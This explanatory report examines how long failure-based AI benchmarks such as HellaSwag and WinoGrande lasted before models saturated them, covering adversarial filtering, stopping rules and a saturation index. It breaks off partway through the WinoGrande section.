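# How long test sets built from AI failures last before frontier models saturate them

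## How test sets are built from model failures, and when one counts as saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with official answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks cover a subject or a skill, but some are made of items that their makers wrote, selected or designed because the models of the day did badly on them. Such a benchmark is a failure set. Most failure sets have items that are easy for ordinary people, though a few have items that only specialists can answer. As later models score higher, the set eventually stops measuring progress, which researchers call saturation. The time from a set's public release to its saturation is its interval.

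*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 24 November 2026, presents 544 prompts that most people find easy and that leading models still sometimes get wrong. One of them shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. A company that wants to hand such work to a model needs to estimate how long the weakness will last. It can find comparable failure sets from the past, measure how long each lasted, and use the spread of those intervals as a first guess. Forecasters call the group of past cases a reference class, and the frequency or speed of an event within that group a base rate.

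The method only works if people agree on when a past test set became saturated, and the mug-counting benchmark shows how hard that can be. At its release, the five best models already answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, so the set was close to saturated by that measure. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which gives credit only when a model is right on repeated runs and on all four related versions of a prompt. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score, which left room for improvement.

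### What a score depends on

A language model acquires its abilities in training, during which software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit a large body of text. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers first train a model on unlabelled text and may then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one particular task. In prompting, the tester writes the task into the model's input, with either no solved examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot), and the model's internal numbers stay the same.

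The date a test set saturates depends partly on whether models are fine-tuned for it. HellaSwag, a 2019 set in which a model picks the sensible ending to a short description, came with tens of thousands of training examples, and its early scores come from fine-tuned models. The HellaSwag paper found that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, needed more than 16,000 examples to get near human performance on the set's predecessor. Testers usually give today's general-purpose models a few examples or none. Models can therefore reach 90% with fine-tuning years before they reach it from a prompt alone.

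The harness is the software around the model during a test. It controls what input the model receives, what information is kept between steps, and what actions the model can take, such as running code. Kelly and colleagues used only tasks with a single question and a single answer so that their results would reflect the model alone. Scores on tasks with many steps also depend on the harness, so two teams with different harnesses can report different scores for the same model.

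Scores can also be too high or too low. Contamination, the presence of test items or near copies of them in a model's training data, raises scores without any gain in ability, so it can make an interval look too short. Label errors, which are items with a wrong official answer or a defective question, lower scores because a model that answers them correctly gets no credit.

Test sets built from model failures are especially prone to label errors. A good model will appear to fail a question whose official answer is wrong, so a procedure that keeps failed questions will keep that one. Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI analysis which found that many of the tasks models failed most often had tests that rejected working solutions.

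### Five ways to build a failure set

The most mechanical method is adversarial filtering, in which a program selects the items or wrong answers that a chosen model cannot tell from the right ones. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, used it with BERT as the filter model, meaning the model whose mistakes decide what goes into the set. People can also do this by hand, as they did for Adversarial NLI (ANLI), where workers wrote sentences to try to make a live model misjudge whether one statement follows from another. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, later turned this procedure into a public platform. BIG-Bench Hard consists of the 23 tasks, from a collection of 204, on which no language model had beaten the average human rater, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan,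 Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from specialists, ran each one on leading models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. The researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles he began in 2019, to test the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He chose that ability because he thought AI lacked it, and he used no filter model.

When a model is used to filter test items, the low score at release is partly a result of that filtering. BERT scored 47.3% on HellaSwag against 95.6% for people, but BERT was also the filter used to select the wrong answer options. A later model with different weaknesses may score much higher on the same items. Kiela and colleagues concede that nobody can account for models that do not yet exist, but they argue that a mixed group of filter models is a fair stand-in if those models are already strong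 at the task.

Filters also vary widely in strictness. A seed prompt, the original from which related versions derive, got into Humanity's First Exam if any of five models made one mistake in four tries. A single error in twenty attempts was therefore enough, which partly explains the very high scores at release. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) raised the difficulty of each task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* until two reference models both scored below 70%. Humanity's Last Exam had a stricter filter still, since one correct answer could disqualify a question. A test set built with a stricter filter takes longer to saturate, even if models improve at the same pace.

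### When the clock starts and stops

Each interval starts on the day the test set becomes public. That date is on record for every set, and it is when an outside forecaster first hears of the failures. An earlier start could be justified because the failures are older than the release. The seed prompts of Humanity's First Exam, for example, date from May and June 2026, about half a year before publication. But makers rarely record the day on which a model failed each item.

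The end is harder to fix. Researchers use the word "saturated" for several different states, and three stopping rules cover most of them.

Under the **human-baseline rule**, a test set counts as saturated when a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) first equals or exceeds the human baseline. This baseline is the score of the people whom the makers tested, and testing methods vary widely. For HellaSwag, five crowd workers answered each question and Zellers and colleagues took the majority vote. This produced a baseline of 95.6%, and one worker alone would probably have scored lower. The baseline of 83.7% for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, comes from nine people. Its makers used to state on its website that people outperformed every model tested, the best being Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since struck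 that statement out. Testing another nine people might well have shifted the baseline by more than this two-point gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, but few of the older failure sets include all of these details.

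The **gap rule** stops the clock when a frontier model has closed 90% of the distance between the best score at release and the human baseline. It builds on a scale that Kiela and colleagues used to draw several benchmarks on one chart, with the score at release at minus one and human performance at zero. On that scale the rule asks for minus 0.1. In the form of a fraction, with s for the new score, s₀ for the best score at release and h for the human baseline, the condition is

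(s − s₀) / (h − s₀) ≥ 0.9

For HellaSwag, the gap is 95.6 − 47.3 = 48.3 points. Nine tenths of that is 43.5, so the test set counts as saturated under the gap rule once a model scores 90.8%. Using 90% of the gap is a convention, and 85% or 95% would be as easy to defend. A threshold below the full gap makes sense because the last few points often consist of label errors and luck in the choice of human testers. A model that reaches the human baseline has closed the whole gap, so the gap rule never gives a later date than the human-baseline rule.

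Some authors use a flat threshold instead. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%. On HellaSwag, this gives almost the same cutoff as the gap rule. On SimpleBench, a model would have to score well above the people tested. Models might never reach 90% on a set with many label errors.

Under the **separation rule**, a test set is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the top models, regardless of how people perform on it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, just as a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, so only scores in the middle allow a comparison. Akhtar and colleagues defend this approach because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because models can remain clearly distinguishable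 after they pass the human level. However, the result depends on which models are compared. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore treats saturation as a fact about a particular group of models at a given date under a stated test procedure, which a single record score is not enough to establish.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues expressed separation as a number between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they started with the scores of the five best models, written as fractions, where s₁ is the highest score and s₅ is the fifth highest.

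The first step sets an effective size for the benchmark. If the set has n items, the effective size m is the square root of n:

m = n^0.5

The calculation uses a reduced item count because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full count, the largest sets would have almost no measurement error and would hardly ever look saturated.

The second step estimates how much the difference between the first and fifth scores could vary by chance, given that the items are only a sample of the questions the makers might have used. This is the standard error of the difference:

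SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

The third step divides the actual difference by that error, and the fourth turns the ratio R into the index S:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If all five models score the same, R is 0 and S is 1. As their scores spread out, S falls quickly towards 0. The authors sort S into five bands: very low (under 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). They count benchmarks in the top two bands as saturated, which applies to 29 of the 60 they examined.

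On a set of 1,000 items, the best model might score 98% and the fifth best 95%. The effective size is about 31.6. The two terms under the root are 0.98 × 0.02 / 31.6 and 0.95 × 0.05 / 31.6, which add up to about 0.0021, so the standard error is about 0.046. Dividing the difference of 0.03 by 0.046 gives R of about 0.65, and the index S is also about 0.65. The benchmark is only moderately saturated, even though its top five models all score between 95% and 98%. If the fifth model had answered four more items correctly, for a score of 95.4%, the index would have been 0.71 and the band "high".

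The choice of the square root matters even more than those four items. The same two scores produce very different results with other effective sizes:

| Effective size | Standard error | R | S | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (item count ignored) | 0.259 | 0.12 | 0.99 | very high |
| 31.6 (square root of 1,000) | 0.046 | 0.65 | 0.65 | moderate |
| 1,000 (full item count) | 0.008 | 3.66 | under 0.00001 | very low |

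Akhtar and colleagues ran this check on their own data. The order of the benchmarks, from least to most saturated, stayed much the same (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92 with the standard setting), but the bands were less stable. Only 23% of benchmarks kept their band when the researchers ignored the item count, and only 18% when they used it in full, although most moved only to a neighbouring band. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks, but the date on which a set crosses 0.7 is imprecise, and a gap of a few months between two such dates means little.

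### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated only if the leading models are statistically alike and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the models are alike but score far below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, perhaps because all current models share a limitation or because the measurement is too noisy.

The index captures only the first condition, because its formula does not measure the distance to a perfect score. The paper uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling. In one of its examples, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for an index of 0.92. In another, the top five scored about 79% on LiveBench, a set that its makers update regularly. Those scores were within 1.1 points of each other, and the index was 0.99. LiveBench is therefore the more saturated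 of the two according to the index, even though the top models still missed about a fifth of the available credit.

Forecasters who confuse saturation with stagnation will go wrong, because a saturated set can show little further progress, while scores on a stagnant one may rise again when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that a technical advance later resolved. The separation rule therefore requires both an index of at least 0.7 and scores near the top of the scale. A stagnant set has not yet saturated, so only a minimum interval is known for it.

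### The record for each case

Comparing seven cases over seven years requires the same six entries for each: the release date, the best score at release, the human baseline, the date each stopping rule was met, the test conditions and the latest known score. This is close to what Akhtar and colleagues asked of their annotators, who noted the publication date, the best result in the original paper and the current top five scores. The entry for the human baseline has to include how it was measured, for the reasons that HellaSwag and SimpleBench illustrate. The test conditions include whether the model was fine-tuned or prompted, how many solved examples it was given and, where it matters, the harness.

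The stopping dates are unavoidably biased late, because each marks the first published score that satisfies a rule, and a model may have been capable of that score for some time before anyone ran the test. The separation rule needs five comparable scores from the same period, which many older sets lack. Without a human baseline, neither the human-baseline rule nor the gap rule can give a date.

The latest known score is often old, because developers stop reporting benchmarks that no longer make their models look good or set them apart. Kazemi and colleagues observed that developers stopped reporting BIG-Bench Hard once scores passed 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a once-standard general-knowledge test, or on MATH-500. According to the same study, not every such gap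 means saturation, since a developer may drop a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons. A case therefore stays open until a published score meets one of the rules.

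## HellaSwag: implausible endings chosen to fool BERT

HellaSwag replaced SWAG, a test set that had lasted about two months. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions built from pairs of consecutive video captions. A model reads the first caption and the opening words of the second, then picks the right continuation from four options. In one question, a woman on a stage sits down at the piano, and in the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

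SWAG came out in August 2018. People answered 88% of its questions correctly, and the best model reached 59%. That October, Google released BERT, which scored over 86%. Under the gap rule, a model saturates SWAG at 85.1% (59 plus nine tenths of the 29-point gap between the best model and people), so BERT saturated it.

### What BERT had learned from SWAG

To find out how BERT had done it, Zellers and colleagues then trained and tested it on versions of SWAG with part of the information missing. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

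| Version of SWAG | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete questions | 86.7% |
| Context removed, endings only | 74.8% |
| Context removed, words of each ending shuffled | 60.4% |

The last version kept only the choice of words in each ending, without the word order or the context. BERT still scored 60.4% on it, higher than the best earlier model scored on intact questions. Shuffling the words while keeping the context lowered BERT's score by less than 10 points.

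Zellers and colleagues concluded that, during fine-tuning, BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of the small, older type of language model that wrote SWAG's wrong endings. Consistent with this explanation, BERT scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG.

### Adversarial filtering as an algorithm

The makers of SWAG had tried to prevent this with adversarial filtering, which they introduced in the same paper. The method needs a generator, which writes candidate wrong endings, and a discriminator, which tries to tell real endings from generated ones. For SWAG, the generator wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and the makers provisionally assigned nine of them. A program then repeats these steps:

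1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the discriminator on the larger part, so that it gives every ending a score f for how real it looks.
3. Find the easy wrong endings in the smaller part. A wrong ending w is easy if f(real ending) > f(w).
4. Swap up to two easy endings per question for unused candidates w′ with f(w′) > f(w).
5. Start again with a new random split, and stop once the discriminator's accuracy no longer falls.

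Because every round splits the data anew, any question can end up in the test part. The finished set is therefore hard for that type of model however later users divide it, even if the model trains on thousands of similar questions.

The filter also collects "wrong" endings that are reasonable. To remove them, crowd workers look at six endings per question, one real and five generated, and HellaSwag discards the generated endings they find realistic. AfLite, a variant of the filter introduced in WinoGrande, removes whole questions instead of swapping answers.

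SWAG's discriminator combined four small models that used features such as length and word choice. The filter brought their accuracy down to near chance, but BERT could detect patterns they missed. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filter on SWAG's candidates with BERT as the discriminator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With candidates from GPT, OpenAI's first language model, it dropped below 30%. For HellaSwag, they therefore used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large, the larger of two BERT versions, as the discriminator.

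### The "Goldilocks zone" of text length

HellaSwag keeps some of SWAG's video captions and adds passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, reprints one of the caption questions. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. In the three wrong endings, she soaps the bucket and blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy, or climbs into a bathtub with it.

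Zellers and colleagues tried WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. After filtering, BERT's accuracy settled at about 35%, 40% and 50% respectively. Longer endings give both a discriminator and people more chances to catch a mistake. The two-sentence WikiHow endings averaged 41 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 13 for the captions. Before the full human check, people got 93.5% of the WikiHow questions right but only 60% of the caption questions.

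HellaSwag uses roughly three sentences of context and two of ending, a length the paper calls a Goldilocks zone. At that length, generated text is usually nonsense to a human reader, but BERT often misses the mistakes.

Several rounds of human checking raised people's score on the captions to 94%. The makers then kept the 25,000 caption questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions on which workers agreed most. The human baseline of 95.6% was therefore measured on questions selected for human agreement. The sample was only 400 questions, which implies a standard error of about one point.

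When HellaSwag launched on 19 May 2019, the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%. The strongest model from before BERT scored 33.3%, compared with 59% on SWAG.

Zellers and colleagues also tried to estimate how well stronger models would do on the set. They filtered WikiHow questions with BERT-Base and then tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It scored 63%. They concluded that a model stronger than the filter would do better, but that the extra strength alone would not solve the task.

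### The forecast of a billion GPU-hours

The HellaSwag paper also contains a forecast of the computing power that human-level accuracy would require. For each known model, Zellers and colleagues estimated the hours of pretraining, the general training before any fine-tuning, on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card (GPU) of the time. Some developers had reported times on Google's own chips, which the researchers converted with a method that mainly counts the time for loading data into memory. They then fitted a log-linear relation, which has the form

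accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(GPU-hours)

Zellers and colleagues assumed that every tenfold increase in computing would add the same number of points. On that basis, they estimated that reaching human level would take 10⁹ GPU-hours, or about 114,000 years on one GPU. They called the estimate rough and said it applied only if neither algorithms nor hardware improved.

The HellaSwag paper gave a reason to expect slow progress. People rarely write down what everyone knows, for example that drivers may have to wait at a red light for more than two seconds. A model that learns from text might therefore need an exponentially growing number of examples to pick up such facts.

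Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) kept a leaderboard for HellaSwag's hidden test questions. On 25 July 2019, 67 days after the launch, RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT, scored 85.2%, which closed 78% of the gap between BERT-Large's score and the human score.

The forecast was conditional and the condition failed, so the quick progress does not strictly refute it. But it was useless for predicting how long HellaSwag would last. The trained models scored between 31.4% and 47.3% at launch, so the line was fitted to a range of at most 16 points and extrapolated over another 48. The forecast also assumed fixed training methods, when those methods were changing within months. The experiment with the weaker filter had been misleading in the same direction.

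Zellers and colleagues also considered that future models might succeed by finding new stylistic patterns. In that case, they recommended building another set in the same format, with the newest models as generator and discriminator. They would consider a task solved only when nobody could build a new hard set for it this way.

That standard distinguishes saturating one test set from mastering the task, but it is hard to apply. The method needs a generator whose text people reject and discriminators accept. Once generators write sensible endings, they no longer produce the wrong answers the test needs. Zellers and colleagues accepted this dependence on generators and expected commonsense inference to remain unsolved until text generation was solved. However, a model may learn to write plausible text before it can judge situations reliably. A failed attempt to build a new set could then mean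 only that the generator no longer produced usable wrong answers.

### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

After RoBERTa, the leaders on the authors' leaderboard gained little for a while. The main scores on the hidden test questions are:

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | fine-tuned | 47.3% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 85.2% |
| March 2020 | ALUM | fine-tuned | 85.6% |
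| March 2021 | UNICORN | fine-tuned | 93.9% |
| October 2022 | DeBERTa-Large | fine-tuned | 95.57% |
| October 2022 | CompassMTL | fine-tuned, three models combined | 95.94% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 base model | prompted, ten examples | 95.3% |

*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) trained a model with 11 billion parameters on six commonsense test sets together, then fine-tuned it on HellaSwag alone. *Two is Better than Many?* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2022) reported a higher score with DeBERTa-Large, a much smaller Microsoft model. Training it to judge each ending separately as right or wrong raised its score from 94.72% to 95.57%.

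In *Task Compass*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) were the first to pass the human baseline on the public HellaSwag leaderboard. They combined three DeBERTa-based models trained on mixtures of related datasets. Each model had 567 million parameters, about a twentieth of UNICORN's size, so better training had helped more than additional size.

Prompted models took longer to reach high scores on HellaSwag. Contextual AI, whose researchers reviewed benchmark progress in 2023, attributed the spread of zero-shot and few-shot testing to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) lists scores of 83.4% for Davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, and 95.3% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 result on HellaSwag's own leaderboard dates from 8 March 2023.

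GPT-4 scored slightly higher on topics absent from HellaSwag's training questions (95.7%) than on the rest (94.8%). RoBERTa had scored about four points lower on the absent topics than on the others, which suggests that its result depended more on the training questions.

Under the gap rule, which requires a score of 90.8%, fine-tuned models saturated HellaSwag in March 2021, after 22 months. Prompted models did so in March 2023, after 46 months. The 46-month interval is the better comparison for recent test sets, because their scores come mostly from prompted models.

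Fine-tuned models took 41 months to reach the human baseline, and the system that reached it was a specialised combination, not a frontier model. GPT-4 scored 0.3 points below the baseline, which itself has an error of about one point, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 matched people. Contextual AI's researchers described HellaSwag as "basically solved" in 2023, and GPT-4 was still first on HellaSwag's own leaderboard when submissions closed in November 2024.

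The separation rule gives a borderline result for October 2022. The four highest known scores were 95.94%, 95.57%, 94.87% and 94.72%, and the highest known candidate for fifth place is UNICORN's 93.9%. With about 10,000 test questions, these scores give a saturation index of 0.65, below the required 0.7. A fifth score of about 94.1% would have raised the index to 0.7.

### What a high score measures

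In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) audited all 10,042 questions in the validation set, the public portion that many developers use in place of the hidden test. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each question with its official answer and had it label defects.

| Defect | All questions | Captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in at least one wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
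| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| More than one equally good ending | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No plausible ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Wrong official answer | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The researchers then tested ten models without the context, much as Zellers and colleagues had tested BERT on SWAG. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92% with the context and about 70% without it. HellaSwag's makers had tried to remove this weakness, yet Qwen's 70% is not far below BERT's 74.8% on SWAG, and BERT, unlike Qwen, had trained on endings without context.

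Contamination is not the main explanation, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong, and memorised answers would have been right. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag does not accurately measure commonsense reasoning and that developers should stop using it in its current state.

A model that gives the same answer without the context may still have used the context when it was present, since a careful person would reject an absurd ending either way. The context clearly helped Qwen, adding about 22 points to its score. But a model can get most of the available points from the endings alone, so a score of 95% is weak evidence that it can reason about situations.

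### How defects shift the date of saturation

Wrong official answers delay saturation, while nonsensical wrong endings bring it forward by making questions easier. If 3.7% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always chose the best ending would score about 96.3%. The gap rule's threshold of 90.8% is about 5.5 points below that limit, but the human baseline of 95.6% is only about 0.7 points below it. The date under the human-baseline rule is therefore much more sensitive to label errors.

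The 21.1% figure for questions with several equally good endings is probably too high. A perfect model would have to guess on those questions, and would score about 89% overall even if each had only two good endings. GPT-4 and the crowd workers both scored above 95% on test questions from the same process. Either the real ending is usually a little better than the others, or both people and models can recognise human writing. Annotators also disagree a great deal about which endings are equally good. When two people annotated 100 questions for a later version of the audit, their lists of such endings overlapped by only 7%.

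Chizhov and colleagues also made a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag. They removed questions with bad grammar, a nonsensical context, a nonsensical right answer, a disputed official answer or several good endings. They also removed questions whose endings differed too much in length, because models tend to prefer longer ones, and questions that at least seven of the ten models answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 questions, 15.2% of the original set. The public release, PleIAs' *GoldenSwag* (2025), includes the annotations.

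Small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while the two larger models, each with 32 billion parameters, scored higher. Without the context, the small models fell below chance. Part of that drop is by design, because the last step used the same models as a filter.

The larger models' improvement suggests that defects had lowered their scores more than easy questions had raised them. A clean HellaSwag would probably have saturated somewhat earlier, but Chizhov and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on GoldenSwag, so how much earlier is unknown.

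GPT-4's results fit this pattern. It scored 90.1% on the caption questions, where most of the serious defects are, compared with 94.0% for people. On the WikiHow questions it scored 98.0%, compared with 96.5% for people. But the correct WikiHow endings come from a public website, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training.

### Case record

| Entry | Fine-tuned models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
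| Release | 19 May 2019 | 19 May 2019 |
| Best score at release | 47.3% (BERT-Large, also the filter model) | none published at launch |
| Human baseline | 95.6% (majority of five crowd workers, 400 questions) | same |
| Gap rule (90.8%) | March 2021, 22 months | March 2023, 46 months |
| Human-baseline rule | October 2022, 41 months | 0.3 points short in March 2023 |
| Separation rule | borderline in October 2022 | too few comparable scores |
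| Best known test score | 95.94% (CompassMTL, October 2022) | 95.3% (GPT-4 base model, ten examples, March 2023) |

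## WinoGrande: pronoun puzzles with the easy items filtered out

WinoGrande is a large set of sentence puzzles modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a test of machine understanding. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

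Because of the pairing, any clue that does not depend on the changed word gives the same answer for both sentences and is wrong for one of them. A program that always picks the nearest noun, for example, gets exactly half the questions right. Levesque and his colleagues expected that a machine would need common sense to do much better.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe what happened next in their paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of these researchers had helped to build the original test. At the test's only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems. In June 2019 a fine-tuned model reached 89.0% on one variant of the challenge, and that November another reached 90.1% on the standard 273 sentences. People usually score between 92% and 96%.

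### How the makers collected the puzzles

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the existing puzzles. They wanted a much larger set with fewer such patterns, so they paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences. Each writer had to use a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which kept the topics varied, and the two sentences had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender, others about two objects. In the finished puzzles, a blank replaces the pronoun and the model chooses between two ways to fill it.

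Other workers then checked every question, and the makers discarded those that people got wrong, found ambiguous or could answer from word association alone. About 50,000 questions remained.

Checking questions one at a time cannot reveal a pattern that runs through thousands of them. In one pair, a rock kept its balance on a mountain while a log tumbled down, because "it" was better situated for stability in one version and poorly situated in the other. A model that has learned to match favourable phrases with the object that did well, and unfavourable phrases with the one that did badly, can answer both versions without using any knowledge of rocks or logs.

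### AfLite step by step

To find such patterns, Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote AfLite, the question-deleting variant of HellaSwag's filter. It is lighter than the original because it does not retrain a large model in every round. With the settings of the final version, it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then drop those questions from the set, which leaves about 44,000.
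2. Use the tuned model to convert each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier, which only weights and adds up the numbers, to predict the right option. Let it predict the answers to all the other questions. Do this 64 times with new random draws.
4. Score each question e by how often the classifiers got it right when it was not in their training sample:

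score(e) = correct predictions for e / all predictions for e

5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer have a score of at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or when no more than 10,000 are left.

The filter kept 12,282 questions. That is above its 10,000-question cutoff, so it must have stopped because it was running out of easy questions to delete.

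Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence compares the embeddings of questions whose first option is right (p) with those of questions whose second option is right (q), after each embedding is reduced to a single number. A value of zero would mean that the two groups look the same. AfLite cut the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12. In an earlier run with BERT, it fell from 0.66 to 0.02, while deleting questions at random only lowered it to 0.65, so the drop comes from which questions AfLite removed and not from how many.

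In many pairs, the filter also deleted one sentence and kept the other, which removed the safeguard that the pairs were meant to provide. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the questions in the filtered set had lost their paired sentence.

### Two versions in four months

The first version of WinoGrande, from July 2019, used BERT as its filter model. The best system scored 61.6% on it, and people scored 90.8%. RoBERTa came out the same month, making BERT outdated as a filter. The makers then filtered the questions again with RoBERTa and published the result in November 2019. On this version, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%, based on the majority vote of three crowd workers. Later scores refer to the November version, so WinoGrande's interval starts in November. Counting from July would add four months.

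Yejin Choi, one of WinoGrande's creators, told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2020) that common sense was "not yet common" in machines. She cited models that scored close to human level on the original challenge but between 59% and 79% on WinoGrande, depending on how much of the training data they could use.

The gap at release was 14.9 points, which is small for a failure set (HellaSwag's was 48.3). RoBERTa did fairly well on questions filtered with its own embeddings because AfLite removes only what a linear classifier can detect, while fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. Under the gap rule, WinoGrande counts as saturated once a model reaches 92.5% (79.1 plus nine tenths of 14.9).

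### Scores of fine-tuned and prompted models

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 79.1% |
| March 2020 | T5 | fine-tuned | 84.6% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | prompted, a few examples | 77.7% |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | fine-tuned | 89.4% |
| March 2021 | UNICORN | fine-tuned | 91.3% |
| January 2022 | MT-NLG | prompted, a few examples | 78.9% |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | fine-tuned, validation set | 96.1% |
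| March 2023 | GPT-4 | prompted, five examples | 87.5% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | prompted, five examples | 88.5% |

In *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas* (2020), Lin, Yang and colleagues produced the result for T5, a Google model. They turned each puzzle into two statements, one per option, and chose the one that T5 rated as following more strongly from the sentence. A year later UNICORN, the multi-task model that also led on HellaSwag, closed 82% of the gap between RoBERTa's score and the human score. It was still 1.2 points below the gap rule's threshold.

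Google's *ST-MoE* (2022) reported the first score above both thresholds. The model has 269 billion parameters, only a fraction of which are active for any given word. After fine-tuning, it scored 96.1% on WinoGrande and made a similar gain on ANLI. The best previous score for a model given no examples was 73.4%, so fine-tuning added more than 20 points at that time.

Prompted models never caught up with fine-tuned ones on WinoGrande. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, scored 88.5% according to HyperAI's public ranking, *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*. UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned question-answering model, had scored higher in 2020. On HellaSwag, prompted models had been only two years behind.

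No prompted frontier model has a recorded score of 94%, or even the 92.5% that the gap rule requires. Laboratories stopped reporting results on the test before any model had such a score. GPT-4 still leads the 21 models in LLM Stats' *Winogrande*. In another tracker, LLM Reference's *WinoGrande*, the most recent high score is 87.8%, from November 2026, by ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model in Baidu's lighter Flash line. The same tracker lists three results from Cloudflare of 93.5% to 97.5%, but marks them as not comparable because Cloudflare used its own decision format for each puzzle.

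Today's best models would very probably exceed 94%, given how far they have advanced on harder tests since 2024. But nobody has published such a score, so saturation remains unconfirmed for prompted models. The minimum interval is therefore 52 months, ending in March 2024, when a frontier model last fell short. Extending it to the end of 2026 would count almost three years without measurements as time in which models kept falling short.

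The separation rule is also inconclusive. The five best comparable scores for prompted models are 88.5%, 87.8%, 87.5%, 85.4% and 85.1%, which give a saturation index of about 0.8, above the required 0.7. But all five models score well below people, so this looks more like stagnation than saturation. The scores are also spread over more than three years.

WinoGrande remains useful for weaker models. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, compares 16 small open models on it, and they score between 61% and 71%.

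### Why reporting moved to the validation set

The makers published the answers to the training and validation questions but kept the answers to the 1,767 test questions private. The project's file list, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *WinoGrande*, includes no labels for the test questions. Developers had to submit their predictions to an official leaderboard to get a test score.

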